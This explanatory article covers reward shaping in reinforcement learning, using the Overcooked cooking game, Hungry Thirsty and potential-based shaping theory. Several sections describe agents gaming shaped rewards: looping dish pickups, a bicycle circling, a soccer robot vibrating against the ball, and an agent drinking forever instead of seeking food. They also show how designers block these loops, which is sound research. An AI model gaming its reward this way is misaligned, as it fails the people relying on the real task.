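# Reward shaping and its failures in agents that learn to cooperate with humans

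## Sparse goals, shaped rewards and the two-cook kitchen

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn numerical rewards. Many tasks give a reward only when the whole job is done. An untrained agent that acts at random may never finish the job, and then it has nothing to learn from. In reward shaping, the designer adds small rewards for steps that usually lead towards the goal. The online textbook chapter *Reward shaping* describes these as "small intermediate 'fake' rewards". They are fake because nobody wants the steps for their own sake, and an agent can learn to collect the extra rewards without doing the job.

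Shaping is harder when the agent has a partner. Two agents may contribute to a step for which only one receives the points, and habits that earned high rewards in training may not suit the person the agent later works with. Nearly all the evidence on shaped rewards and human partners comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* or its descendants. In the simplified game, two cooks share a kitchen and score points for the soups they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to test whether agents trained only with other agents could work with people.

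### From rewards to behaviour

A *state* is a full description of the kitchen at one moment: where the two cooks stand, which way they face, what they hold and what is in each pot. At every time step each cook picks an *action*, and the pair of actions determines the next state. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. It is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each available action, and learning means adjusting the network's weights.

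After each step the environment pays a *reward*, which is simply a number and is very often zero. One game from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Carroll and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Researchers generally train agents on the discounted return but report the undiscounted score.

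The reward for the task itself is *sparse* if it arrives only on success, such as 20 points for a delivered soup. A *shaped reward* is anything the designer adds during training for intermediate steps. The learner then trains on a combination of the two,

r(training) = r(sparse) + w · r(shaped),

where w is the weight of the shaped part. Performance is a matter of the sparse reward alone.

Most of the agents in this literature learn by a policy-gradient method, which changes the policy directly in whatever direction raises the return. The usual choice is PPO, short for proximal policy optimization. The learner plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. A second network, the critic, estimates the return V(s) to expect from each state s. The learner then compares what happened after each action with what the critic had predicted:

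δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

A positive δ means the step went better than predicted. To give an action some credit for what happened later, PPO adds the δ's of later steps to the action's own δ, with shrinking weights. The total is the action's *advantage*. The learner makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a cap on how far one update may move the policy. Then it discards the batch and plays again.

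The calculation treats a point for delivering a soup the same as a shaping point for putting an onion in a pot, so the policy learns to do more of whatever earns points. If every reward in the batch is zero and the critic correctly predicts zero, every advantage is also zero, and the policy gets no learning signal from the rewards.

Even after a first success, credit spreads slowly to earlier actions. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) used settings that multiply the weight on a later temporal-difference error, δ, by about 0.94 per step. An onion placed 30 steps before a delivery therefore receives about 16% of the delivery's δ. The rest of the credit arrives only after the critic has learned that a kitchen with onions in the pot is worth more than one without. A bonus given when the onion is placed avoids this delay.

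### The kitchen

The game takes place on a small grid of floor tiles, counters, pots, dispensers and a serving area. Each cook has six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with the tile it faces. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions into a pot and leave them to cook for 20 steps. One cook then takes a dish, transfers the soup into it and carries it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. Onions and dishes are unlimited, and the cooks try to deliver as many soups as they can in a 400-step episode.

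In the original game, the aim was always to make a three-onion soup. Later versions of the simulator changed this. Under the current rules, as given in the prompt printed in *ToM2Vec* (2026), a cook starts the pot by hand and can do so with one, two or three ingredients inside. A soup earns points only if its contents match an order, so cooks can now make soups that earn nothing.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, and most later work uses the same ones. The table lists them with scores from *OvercookedV2* by Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), who trained ten agents per kitchen with PPO and paired each with a copy of itself. Dividing a score by 20 gives the number of soups.

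| Layout | What the cooks have to coordinate | Average score with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Movement in a tight shared space, where collisions are easy | 259 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does what: each side of the kitchen suits a different part of the job | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Travel between opposite corners without blocking each other | 214 |
| Forced Coordination | Passing things over a counter, since neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 |
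| Counter Circuit | A less obvious plan: handing onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it | 163 |

Forced Coordination is the only layout where a cook cannot make up for a useless partner. One side has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots, so a soup needs work from both. In Asymmetric Advantages the cooks also stand in separate areas, but each area has its own ingredients, dishes and serving counter, and the cooks share the pots in the middle. One competent cook can score there alone, though two who divide the work sensibly score more.

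### Why random play finds no soup

Under the original rules, one soup takes nine successful "interact" actions: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each to pick up a dish, take out the soup and deliver it. If the pot must be started by hand, it takes ten. As a rough model, suppose random play completes each next step independently with probability p before it undoes its progress or runs out of time. The chance of completing the nine-step soup is then p⁹, while the chance of getting a single onion into a pot is p².

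| Chance p of each step | First onion in the pot (2 steps) | Delivered soup (9 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 512 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 25 | 1 in about 2 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion |

The real chances are not independent. A cook that wanders past the dispenser can come back to it, two cooks act at once, and an onion left on a counter is still usable. But there is little reason to think p is high. If fetching an onion takes two particular moves and an "interact", a cook acting at random does all three in a row with probability (1/6)³, or 1 in 216. The enormous difference between the table's two columns still holds, and it is the case for shaping. A random beginner will get an onion many times in an afternoon's training but may never get as far as a soup.

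Urgun and Gungor's experiments agree with the arithmetic. They trained agents on the task reward alone in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, with five runs of 409,600 steps (1,024 full episodes) in each kitchen. The average final score was 0.0 in both. Their setup was strict because it used the newer simulator, where a stray "interact" can start a pot before it holds three onions, and only three-onion soup earned a reward. A much longer run might eventually have produced a delivery.

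Sparse reward does not always have this effect. The same paper also tested Level-Based Foraging, a game in which two agents must stand by a piece of food together to load it, on a 10 × 10 grid in episodes of 50 steps. Agents with the task reward alone averaged 0.704 on a scale from 0 to 1, and agents with a hand-made shaped reward averaged 0.664, a difference well within the variation between runs. The shaped reward sped up early learning but did not improve the final result. Even unskilled agents succeed often enough in this game to learn from the task reward alone.

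The rarity of success under early play seems to matter more than the reward coming at the end. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, quantified this distinction in a model simple enough to solve on paper. An agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward if it ends up close to a target. It learns by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which PPO descends. The strength of the learning signal depends on the probability of hitting the target, which falls exponentially with distance. If E is the squared distance between the agent's initial aim and the target, in units of the target's effective size, learning time grows roughly as e^(E/2)/E once E is large. Raising E from 10 to 20 makes learning take some fifty to sixty times longer. The number of time steps before the reward had almost no effect on how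 long the agent took to learn to reach the target. It only added a later phase in which the agent straightened its route.

The model leaves out the order in which a soup's steps must be done. Its agent reaches the target through the sum of its moves, so no move is a precondition for another. In Overcooked, each further required step makes success both later and rarer, and the two effects are hard to separate. Still, the result is a good reason to blame the rarity of success, p⁹, more than the 400 steps.

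The share of a task's transitions that are rewarded is also not a reliable measure of its difficulty. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) gives the example of a maze with 101 possible transitions, 3 of which lead to the goal. Removing up to four unrewarded transitions raised the rewarded share from 3 in 101 to as much as 3 in 97, but random exploration reached the goal less often. Some unrewarded steps lead toward the reward, and designers add bonuses to encourage agents to take them.

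### Seventeen points beside twenty

The Overcooked simulator comes with a ready-made set of *event bonuses*, shaped rewards that it pays each time a named event happens. Carroll and colleagues named the events without giving their sizes in the paper. Urgun and Gungor list the values in version 1.1.0 of the simulator. A cook earns 3 points when it puts an ingredient into a pot, 3 when it takes a dish at a useful moment and 5 when it lifts a cooked soup out of the pot. Each bonus goes only to the cook that performs the event. One correct soup, made without wasted effort, therefore carries

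3 × 3 + 3 + 5 = 17

points of shaped reward beside its 20 points of sparse reward. At full weight, nearly half of the 37 points that the team trains on come from steps on the way.

Discounting further reduces the delivery reward relative to the bonuses, because the bonuses arrive first. In an invented but plausible timetable, onions go into the pot at steps 10, 20 and 30, a cook takes a dish at step 40 and the soup at step 52, and the delivery follows at step 60. With γ = 0.99, the bonuses are worth about 12.4 points from the start of the episode and the delivery about 10.9, so the bonuses make up slightly more than half of the discounted return. This does no harm for a team that already makes soups reliably, since the same behaviour earns both.

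The dish bonus rewards only "useful" pickups so that a cook can't earn points by fetching dishes that nobody needs, but the definition of "useful" varies. Carroll and colleagues rewarded taking a dish while a soup was cooking. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) counts a pickup as useful when no dishes are lying on the counter. Both conditions are guesses, coded in advance, about when taking a dish helps.

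The sizes of the bonuses also vary, which makes scores that include shaped reward hard to compare between papers. JaxMARL, a widely used library of multi-agent environments, keeps the values 3, 3 and 5 in its version, according to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). CoGrid's reimplementation of *Overcooked* has no dish bonus, so it gives 14 points per soup in addition to the 20 for delivery, and its soups cook for 30 steps instead of 20. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), the only bonus is one point per ingredient, which adds 3 points per soup to the 20. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test for vision-language models, awards 2 points for each event and 10 for the delivery, so the events leading to a delivery are worth as much in total as the delivery itself. It also includes the event points in the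 score it reports.

Carroll and colleagues *annealed* the shaped reward, meaning that they lowered its weight w in a straight line to zero as training went on.

### Partners made of copies and partners made of recordings

In *self-play*, the agent trains with a copy of itself, so both cooks improve together and the designer needs no data from people. The scores in the layout table come from this kind of training. They show that PPO can learn the game well, but not that the agent can play with anybody else. Two copies can settle on an arbitrary habit, such as always going clockwise round the ring, that works perfectly as long as both have it.

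*Cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs, is an easy-to-run proxy for *zero-shot coordination*, the ability to work well with a partner never met in training. Gessler and colleagues found almost no loss in Cramped Room, where agents averaged 259 in self-play and 257 in cross-play. In Coordination Ring the average fell from 214 to 96, and in Counter Circuit from 163 to 59. They then repeated the self-play training but started episodes from situations reached when different agents played together. The cross-play average in Counter Circuit rose to 140, although no agent had trained with an unfamiliar partner. Much of the loss therefore came from agents handling unfamiliar situations badly, not from incompatible plans. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination and built a successor, OvercookedV2, with recipes that only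 some of the cooks can see.

That successor stayed difficult for less than two years. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write the cooks' policies as program code and revise them after trial games. In one of the hardest kitchens, where partners must work out a convention during play, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points in cross-play, compared with 23 for the best earlier method. The problems with shaped rewards apply to agents that learn by trial and error from points, and researchers still train nearly all the cooks they have tested with people this way.

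Practicing with people is slow and expensive for an agent that needs millions of steps, so Carroll and colleagues also built a *human model*, a policy that imitates recorded play. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the game in pairs through a web page. They discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per layout. The model therefore imitates a small number of reasonably competent players.

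They built the model from the recordings by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a classifier to predict which of the six actions the person took in a given situation. The input was a list of 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion and of the nearest pot with a soup ready, because there were too few games for a network to learn from the raw grid. The clones tended to freeze or to walk into each other indefinitely, so a hand-written rule made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

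An agent can then train with the clone as its partner. Carroll and colleagues built the clone into the environment, so its moves were part of how the kitchen responded to the agent, and ran PPO as usual. In most kitchens, the agent at first got stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves although a quite different one would do better. Because the clone could already make soup, the agent relied on it to earn the points and never learned to cook properly. Carroll and colleagues fixed this by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the clone. Forced Coordination didn't need this fix, since neither cook can earn anything there alone.

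Testing the finished agent with the same clone it trained with would give it credit for learning that clone's quirks. Carroll and colleagues had therefore split the recorded games randomly in half before any cloning. They used one half to build the model for training and the other to build a separate model, the *human proxy*, which they held back for testing. They trained five candidates for each model and picked one of each by hand so that the proxy played slightly better than the training model, much as a real person would play better than an imitation.

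The split guards against memorising one clone, but the two models are still similar. Both come from the same pool of players and the same 64 features, and neither adapts to its partner during a game the way people do. Paired with themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average human in the first three kitchens and clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. A good score with the proxy is therefore weaker evidence about people in those two kitchens, where coordination takes the most planning. Carroll and colleagues thought their training model probably resembled the proxy more than it resembled a real person, and they later tested the agents with 60 human players.

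## How a bonus for a step can pay better than finishing the task

A bonus for a step does harm when an agent can get more reward by repeating the step than by finishing the task. The reward per timestep matters more than the size of the bonus. A three-point bonus is small beside a twenty-point reward for finishing, but an agent that can collect the bonus every other timestep can get 600 points from it in a 400-timestep game.

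### The condition for a loop

Suppose an agent can collect a bonus b every k steps without getting any further with the task. It could instead complete the task every T steps, earning the task reward R and, on the way, bonuses that add up to B. In a game of H steps, the loop yields about bH/k points and the task about (R + B)H/T. The length of the game cancels out, and the loop pays better when

b/k > (R + B)/T.

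If repeating the step also has a cost, b is what remains after subtracting it.

H cancels only because the agent can start the task again. If success ends the episode, the agent receives R + B only once, but it can keep collecting reward from the loop until time runs out. Any positive b then makes the loop more rewarding than finishing if the game is long enough. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small example. A bicycle moves along a row of states towards a goal worth 100 points. Each move loses 1 point, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move back followed by a move forward therefore gains −1 + 2 = 1 point. With no time limit and no discounting, a bicycle next to the goal can earn more by moving back and forth than by taking the 100 points, and the same would be true of any fixed prize.

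Discounting limits the total reward an agent can get from shuttling. If the agent starts next to the goal, that total is (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), which is 49 points at γ = 0.99 and 499 at γ = 0.999. Shuttling becomes worth more than finishing the task at about γ = 0.995, so the same bonus is harmless at the first of these ordinary discount settings but leads the agent to shuttle instead of finishing at the second.

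For a task that starts again after each success, let the loop's bonus arrive at the end of every k steps. Its discounted value is the geometric series b(γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + γ³ᵏ + …). Let rᵢ stand for each payment in one round of the task, including the final reward, and tᵢ for the step at which it arrives. The loop pays better when

bγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ) > (Σ rᵢ γ^tᵢ)/(1 − γᵀ).

When γ is close to 1, 1 − γᵏ is close to k(1 − γ), and the formula reduces to the simpler one. A lower γ usually makes the loop more valuable relative to finishing the task, because the loop's points come quickly and the task's largest reward comes last.

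### Picking up the same dish all game

In the standard kitchen, a correct soup earns 17 points in bonuses and 20 for delivery. Suppose a practised pair delivers one every 40 steps, an invented but plausible time. The pair then earns 37/40, or about 0.93, points per step.

Suppose the dish bonus gave 3 points for any pickup, without conditions. A cook facing a counter with a dish on it could pick the dish up and put it down again with two "interact" actions, earning 3 points every 2 steps. Over 400 steps, the cook would collect 600 points of shaped reward while the team delivered nothing. Ten soups would have earned 370 points, including 200 for deliveries.

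Discounting widens the gap. Suppose γ = 0.99 and, in an invented timetable, onions go into the pot at steps 4, 8 and 12, a cook takes a dish at step 28 and the soup at step 33, and the delivery follows at step 40. If play continued forever, the loop would be worth 148 points and the soups 83. Each soup also earns one dish bonus, so the two would be worth the same at a bonus of about 1.79 points without discounting and 1.63 with it. A designer who checked a bonus of 1.75 against undiscounted scores would think it safe, but the agent trains on the discounted return and would do better by looping.

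The result also depends on how fast the agent can repeat the step. If only dishes from the dispenser earned the bonus, the cook would have to turn to a counter, put the dish down and turn back before taking another. This four-step loop would earn 0.75 points per step, less than the practised pair earns from soup. But a pair that needs 60 steps per soup earns only 0.62 points per step, and beginners earn far less. During training, the loop can therefore earn more than the soups the agent is currently able to make, even if better soup-making would eventually earn more.

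Carroll and colleagues gave a bonus for a dish only while a soup was cooking, which blocks the endless loop. The cooks have to fill a pot before a dish earns anything. The soup then cooks for 20 steps, and once it is ready, dishes earn nothing until somebody empties the pot and fills it again. If nobody does, a cook can collect at most ten dish bonuses from that pot, or 30 points, in the whole game. To keep earning bonuses, the cooks have to keep making soup, and once they have a soup in a dish, delivering it adds 20 points.

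While each soup cooks, a cook with nothing else to do could still pick up the same dish ten times and earn 27 points more than one useful pickup brings. Some other versions of the game prevent even this repetition by giving the bonus only when no dish is lying on a counter.

### Faults in the reward and faults in the learning

An agent trained with event bonuses can fail in at least four ways. Some of these failures are the best possible behaviour under the reward it trained on, while others score badly even on that reward, which means the agent has not learned well.

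| Outcome | Example in the kitchen | Is it the best policy under the shaped reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated step | Picking up and putting down a dish all game | Yes, if b/k > (R + B)/T |
| A wrong product that still earns bonuses | A soup that matches no order | Only if its bonuses, divided by the time it takes, exceed (R + B)/T |
| A step done more often than needed | Extra dish pickups while a soup cooks | Yes, if the extra steps take no time from the task, or pay more per step than the task does |
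| A slow but successful routine | A soup every 60 steps where 40 would do | No |

The arithmetic for the loop also applies to unnecessary actions added while making soup. If such an action earns b and delays the soup by d steps, the average reward per step becomes (R + B + b)/(T + d). This is higher than (R + B)/T exactly when b/d is higher than (R + B)/T. So if nothing limits the repetition, an agent that gains from one extra pickup gains even more by repeating the pickup and never making soup. Adding useless actions while still delivering soups is therefore optimal only where the bonus runs out, as it does when cooking ends, or where the agent would otherwise be waiting.

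Making the wrong product is usually a failure of learning. A one-onion soup, which the newer rules allow, earns 11 points in bonuses. With a single pot, the pair would have to finish one every 12 steps to match the return from correct soups, but the cooking itself takes 20 steps. A slow routine is always a failure of learning if a faster one exists. Each soup earns the same 37 points, so making more of them raises both the shaped return and the task score. The agent may still be stuck, because the faster routine may require both cooks to change what they do at the same moment.

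An agent may repeat a step because the reward is faulty or because it hasn't yet learned anything better. The four-step dispenser loop earns less than a soup every 40 steps, yet a beginner may settle into it because it beats anything the beginner can do so far. To tell which fault is present, a designer can compare the total shaped reward for the odd behaviour with the total for a competent routine, perhaps one written by hand. If the odd behaviour earns more, the designer has to change the reward, because longer training or a better algorithm will only make the agent more skilful at that behaviour. If it earns less, the reward may be fine and the agent may need more exploration or different partners.

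### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In a standard example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They noted that the reinforcement function "actually rewarded" this behaviour.

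An agent riding a bicycle in circles approaches the goal for half of each lap and moves away for the other half. Suppose it receives a bonus proportional to the distance gained and no penalty for the distance lost. If the goal is far away, each lap gains about twice the circle's radius over a length of 2π times the radius, so circling earns 1/π (about a third) as much per metre as riding straight to the goal. But if the ride ends at the goal, the bonuses end too. Without a separate reward for reaching the goal, circling would therefore earn more in total once the agent had ridden a little over three times the initial distance to it. Adding such a reward only increases the distance the agent must circle to earn more. Subtracting as much for each metre lost as the agent receives for each metre gained would make the total for every lap zero, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

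Later accounts change some details of the bicycle story. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the bicycle riding in small circles near the goal, and Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), describe a bonus for balancing, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm blamed a bonus for direction. A balancing bonus could also cause a loop, since a rider who stays upright collects it wherever the bicycle goes.

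The soccer story goes back to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which set out the theory of safe shaping. A robot received a reward for touching the ball, a sensible step towards scoring, and learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it again and again. In the loop condition, k is a step or two, while T is the time needed to take the ball up the field and score.

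Andre and Teller, in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, describe a soccer team from the same period whose scoring system rules this out. They evolved the players' programs for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition, selecting them by their scores for a whole game. The score had parts for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the opponents' half. They capped each part and scaled down the less important ones so that all of those together counted for less than the next one up, which meant that no number of kicks could make up for a missing goal. A kick also counted only if the ball rolled just out of kicking range, so tapping it on the spot earned nothing. Once a team had learned to score goals, the smaller parts had almost no effect on selection.

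Another approach is to use only penalties for shaping. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes one team's solution for teaching a simulated skeleton to walk. The team's agents had been standing still because the original reward included only a small penalty for not moving. The team multiplied that penalty by eight, up to a maximum, and added penalties for faults such as crossed legs and unbent knees. It also tried positive bonuses but dropped them because the agents pursued these "fake rewards". An agent can't gain by repeating a step if the shaping reward is never above zero. However, an agent that can end the episode early may do so to escape the penalties.

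### How people write rewards by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how often designers make this mistake. Their 30 participants knew reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Drinking is a step toward eating, so a reward for not being thirsty works much like a dish bonus.

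Participants had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten won $10. They tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions. All the available algorithms could learn from the task score alone, but 97% of participants shaped the reward.

Booth and colleagues then tested the reward functions separately from the learning process. They used value iteration, a planning method that computes a near-optimal policy without trial and error, to find the best policy for each submitted reward function. They then compared its task score with that of the best policy for the task itself. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted.

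One reward function gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. A rough calculation shows why the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. In the harder layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water, so an agent that sets out after a drink has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it is thirsty again. If it succeeds, it can eat for about ten steps at 1 point each, but must then walk nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, at −1 each. Staying at the water earns 0.3 on most steps.

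Another participant's reward function gave 0.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. It passed when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart. The only difference was the longer walk, which increased T. During the session, this participant had pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of searching for food.

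The interviews suggest that participants made these errors because they graded each state on its own. While choosing the numbers, 83% talked about how good or bad each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the agent might visit a state very often. A reward of 0.3 for "hungry but not thirsty" is reasonable as a judgement of one moment, but the agent can collect it 200 times.

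Booth and colleagues also found that participants often fitted a reward function too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that passed in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had rejected another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is less striking than it sounds, because "clearly better" required a gain of only 20,000 points over 5,000 training episodes, or an average of four more fed steps per 200-step episode.

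Their computer experiments support the point more strongly. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' task scores, then changed the discount or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings were barely correlated, at 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order. A smaller test with 107 reward functions and four algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. For two of the algorithms, including PPO, the best of the 107 was the plain task score with no shaping.

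The study covers one toy problem and one hour of work, and seven of the participants were undergraduates. Professionals with more time might make fewer mistakes. But the participants had only four numbers to choose and knew exactly how the agent's success would be measured.

Later work has tried to give designers a warning before they train anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, with Booth and Knox among them, proposed a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Somebody who knows the task compares pairs of recorded behaviours and says which is better. The designer then checks which of the two would have the higher return under the proposed reward. If there are no ties, the score is

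(agreements − disagreements)/(agreements + disagreements),

so it runs from −1 to 1. In the kitchen, a person would prefer a game with ten soups to a game spent picking up a dish, but the unguarded bonus gives them 370 and 600 points. That pair would lower the score. The method can catch a loop only if a recording of something like it is among the pairs, and designers often learn about a loop only after an agent has found it.

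In a test with 11 practitioners choosing between ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, those with access to the alignment score picked one that trained a good agent 41% more often. Writing a reward function is harder than choosing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a craft on a pad. All of them could see which of two recorded landings an expert preferred and what return their weights gave each one. Six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six practitioners' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's.

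The difference is large, but the groups are tiny. The five people without the score averaged 20% with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward function worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, nearly half of the difference would have disappeared. Participants also did only slightly less work with the score, adjusting their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

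## Potential-based shaping: what it guarantees for one learner and for a team

A designer can also rule out profitable loops in advance by subtracting as much reward for each step back as the agent gained for the step forward. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a general form of shaped reward and proved that it never changes which policy is best.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, as a guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the shaped reward

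F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward. Here γ has to be the same discount that the learner uses. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal with these shaped rewards exactly when it is optimal without them.

The proof follows one episode through its states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to the last state, s_N, and adds up the discounted shaped rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

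The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Every potential in the middle cancels, and the sum telescopes to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task goes on forever, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return falls by the same amount, so the entire ranking of policies doesn't change.

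The same holds from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, shaping doesn't change which action is best.

The proof doesn't depend on how the environment works or on whether the potential is sensible. A designer who gave an empty kitchen a higher potential than a full one would slow the agent's learning but would not change the best policy.

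### What "necessary" means

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this form is *necessary*. They wrote that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change to the rewards may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task for one learner). This means that any shaped reward of another form changes the best policy in at least one task, though it may still be harmless in the task at hand.

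Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove this with a small construction in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. An agent can go from state A to state C directly or through state B. If the shaping reward is not potential-based, some choice of states makes its discounted total differ between the two routes. Let Δ be the detour's total minus the direct route's, and suppose Δ is positive. Let the task give a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. The direct route is then better by Δ/2, but adding the shaping reward makes the detour better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the same construction works with the routes exchanged.

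The example depends on choosing the task after seeing the shaped reward. In practice the designer usually knows something about the task. A dish bonus does no harm in a kitchen where looping yields less reward per step than making soup, even though the bonus is not potential-based. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) points out another exception. In a task that never ends, a shaped reward does not change the best policy if its expected value is the same constant for every action in every state. Checking this requires knowing the probability of each next state, which the potential-based form does not need.

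### A potential for the kitchen

The simulator's event bonuses are not potential-based, because the cooks keep the 17 points per soup. A potential can give the same bonuses while a soup is being made and subtract them when it is delivered. In a kitchen with one pot, suppose a state's potential is 3 for each onion in the pot, 3 for an empty dish in a cook's hands and 17 for a soup on a dish. The table uses the timetable from the first section, with γ = 0.99.

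| Step | Event | Event bonus | Φ before and after | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First onion into the pot | 3 | 0 → 3 | 2.97 |
| 20 | Second onion | 3 | 3 → 6 | 2.94 |
| 30 | Third onion | 3 | 6 → 9 | 2.91 |
| 40 | A cook takes a dish | 3 | 9 → 12 | 2.88 |
| 52 | Soup goes onto the dish | 5 | 12 → 17 | 4.83 |
| 60 | Delivery, which also earns 20 from the task | 0 | 17 → 0 | −17 |

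On the steps between events, the agent loses 1% of the current potential, because γΦ − Φ is −0.01Φ. The loss is 0.03 points per step with one onion in the pot and 0.17 with a soup on a dish. Discounted to the start of the game, all the shaping gains and losses add up to exactly zero, whereas the event bonuses came to about 12.4 points. The soup is worth 10.9 points, the same as without shaping.

Under potential-based shaping, a cook that picks up a dish in an otherwise empty kitchen earns 2.97 points and loses 3 when it puts the dish down one step later. That loss is also worth 2.97 after discounting, so the cook gains nothing by repeating the loop. With a bonus that had no condition on when a dish is useful, the same behaviour earned 600 points in a game. Potential-based shaping doesn't need such a condition to be written by hand. If a soup is cooking, the cook loses about 0.18 points per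 loop, the same as it would lose by standing still for two steps. The cook also gains nothing overall from a soup that matches no order, once it has got rid of the soup.

Without the discount in the formula, the shaping reward would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the cook would gain 3 points for picking the dish up and lose 3 × 0.99 for putting it down on the next step, a net gain of 0.03 points per loop.

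### The last step of a 400-step game

In a game that ends, the sum of shaped rewards includes γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on the final state and therefore on what the agent does. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a task reward of 100 but has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent prefers the first whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

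Setting the potential of the last state to zero fixes this. The shaping reward on the final move is then −Φ(s), where s is the state before it, and this cancels that state's potential in the sum. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but that leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum instead.

Overcooked has no natural final state and stops after 400 steps, but Grześ shows that a state where time runs out also counts as final. Suppose a designer gave a soup on a dish a potential of 25 instead of 17, and a cook stands at the serving counter with a soup and one step left. Delivering the soup yields a shaped reward of 20 − 25 = −5, while holding it yields 0.99 × 25 − 25 = −0.25, so the cook does better not to deliver. If the final potential is set to zero, holding the soup yields −25, and delivery is again better by 20 points. With a potential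 of 17, delivery would be better even without setting the final potential to zero, but by only 3.17 points.

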